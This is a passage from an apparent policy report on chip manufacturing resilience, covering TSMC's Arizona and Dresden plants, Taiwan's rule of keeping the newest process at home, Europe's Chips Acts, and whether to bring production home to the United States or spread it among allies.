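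Profits in Arizona have also been uneven. TSMC's American subsidiary earned NT$4.2 billion (about $140 million) in the second quarter of 2025 but only NT$41 million in the third, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025). Investors expected depreciation to rise as TSMC installed machines in the second factory. By July 2026, Chen said the first factory was contributing to profits. Its yields are similar to those in Taiwan, but American factories take longer to build and cost more to run.

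Part of the difficulty has been finding workers. In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of skilled construction workers, and brought in technicians from Taiwan. The factory started production in late 2024 after all. The American chip industry's association estimated in 2023 that 67,000 of the industry's new jobs could go unfilled by 2030. TSMC employs about 3,500 people in Arizona and expects its first three factories to need 6,000.

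TSMC's Arizona site also lacks enough nearby suppliers. Wei has said that chemicals cost several times as much in the United States as in Taiwan, and that TSMC has shipped sulphuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and trucked it to Arizona. Chemical companies will build nearby once the site buys enough. Until then, a blockade of Taiwan that stopped those shipments could also affect the Arizona factory.

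### Taiwan keeps the newest process

TSMC starts each new process in Taiwan because the factory has to work closely with its research engineers, as it explained in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Engineers who developed the process can then visit the production line the same day to find out why chips are failing. The delay before Arizona gets a process varies:

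| Process | Volume production in Taiwan | In Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | late 2022 | third quarter of 2027 |
| 2 nm | late 2025 | 2028 at the earliest |
| A14 | 2028 | no date |

Taiwan's government, which reviews TSMC's large foreign investments, also wants a gap. Its policy has been that overseas factories should stay at least one generation behind, but in late 2025 officials began to speak of two. That could delay Arizona's third factory, depending on how officials count generations. When A14 production starts in Taiwan in 2028, 2-nanometre chips will be two generations behind only if A16 counts as a separate generation, and TSMC treats A16 as part of its 2-nanometre family.

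The delay is less of a problem for AI than it sounds, because Nvidia doesn't always use the newest process. It released its Blackwell chips on a 4-nanometre-class process when 3-nanometre phone chips were already on sale. A plant one generation behind can therefore make very good accelerators, but Taiwan still controls the process that chip designers will need next.

### Europe

The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 aimed to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. The share rose from 8.9% in 2021 to 10.5% in 2025, according to Alliancy's *Le Chips Act 2.0 veut relancer une ambition européenne*. Reaching the target would now take almost two percentage points a year, nearly five times the recent pace. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors judged the target out of reach and cited a forecast of 11.7%.

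The auditors also pointed out that the European Commission controlled only about 5% of the plan's funding. The rest was to come from national governments and companies, so the Commission had set a target it didn't have the means to meet.

The biggest loss was Intel's planned factory in Magdeburg, Germany. The €30 billion project would have included some of Europe's most advanced chip production, and Germany had offered to pay almost €10 billion of the cost. But Intel was losing money, and the subsidy couldn't make up for its shortage of foundry customers. Intel paused the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, together with a packaging plant in Poland.

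TSMC's Dresden plant is going ahead because it has customers. Bosch, Infineon and NXP each own 10% of it, and Germany is paying €5 billion of the total cost of more than €10 billion. The plant should begin production in 2027 and eventually make 40,000 wafers a month, for cars and industrial equipment. Its most advanced process will be 12 nanometres, so in a crisis the plant will help European carmakers more than European AI companies. It could in principle make Axelera's 12-nanometre Metis accelerator, but not SiPearl's 6-nanometre processor or anything like an Nvidia chip.

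The European Commission proposed the Chips Act 2.0 on 3 June 2026 as a successor to the 2023 Chips Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) criticises the 2023 law for concentrating on huge factories and neglecting advanced design, packaging, materials and demand. The new law would let public buyers of critical systems consider where chips come from. It would also speed up permits for strategic projects and set up a system to monitor shortages, which the Nexperia dispute showed Europe lacked.

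Creating demand is a sensible response to what happened in Magdeburg. But public buyers could ignore the origin rules where no alternative exists or the cost is excessive. Europe imports 78% of the chips it uses, so exceptions could be common. The European Parliament and national governments still have to negotiate the law. The Commission has yet to settle the financing with member states and the European Investment Bank, according to Evertiq's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 and Cloud and AI Act* (2026).

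### Bring everything home, or spread it among allies?

The argument for full relocation is that allies may be unable or unwilling to supply the United States in a crisis. South Korea and Japan are close to China, and a war over Taiwan would probably disrupt their ports. An ally might also restrict exports to protect its own companies. A supply chain entirely inside the United States would avoid both dangers.

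Moving production would also be enormously expensive. BIS found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions On Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026). Lutnick has spoken of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, which Taiwan's chief trade negotiator called impossible. Even that would leave the United States reliant on Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory and Japanese film. Many Taiwanese also fear that losing so much of the industry would give Washington less reason to defend them.

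Spreading production among allies costs less, because each country can build on what it already does well. TSMC, for example, plans to make 3-nanometre chips in Japan from 2028. But it matters how governments spread it. Suppose an accelerator needs four steps, each in a different country, and each country has a 2% chance of a serious disruption in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one step stops is

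1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%

which is worse than keeping all four in one country. If each step has two sites in different countries, and either can supply enough, the chance falls to about 0.16%. (Real risks aren't independent, since one war could hit several Asian countries at once, so at least one of the sites should be far away.)

The United States needs a second source only for the steps that Taiwan alone can now perform at scale, not for every step. Arizona is becoming a second source of wafers, and in an emergency AI companies could outbid phone makers for much of its output. They couldn't do the same for CoWoS packaging, because they already use nearly all of it. TSMC puts 70 to 80% of its capital budget into advanced wafer processes, and 10 to 20% into packaging, testing, masks and other items combined. For AI, another packaging plant outside Taiwan would probably provide more protection per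 dollar than a sixth wafer factory in Arizona.
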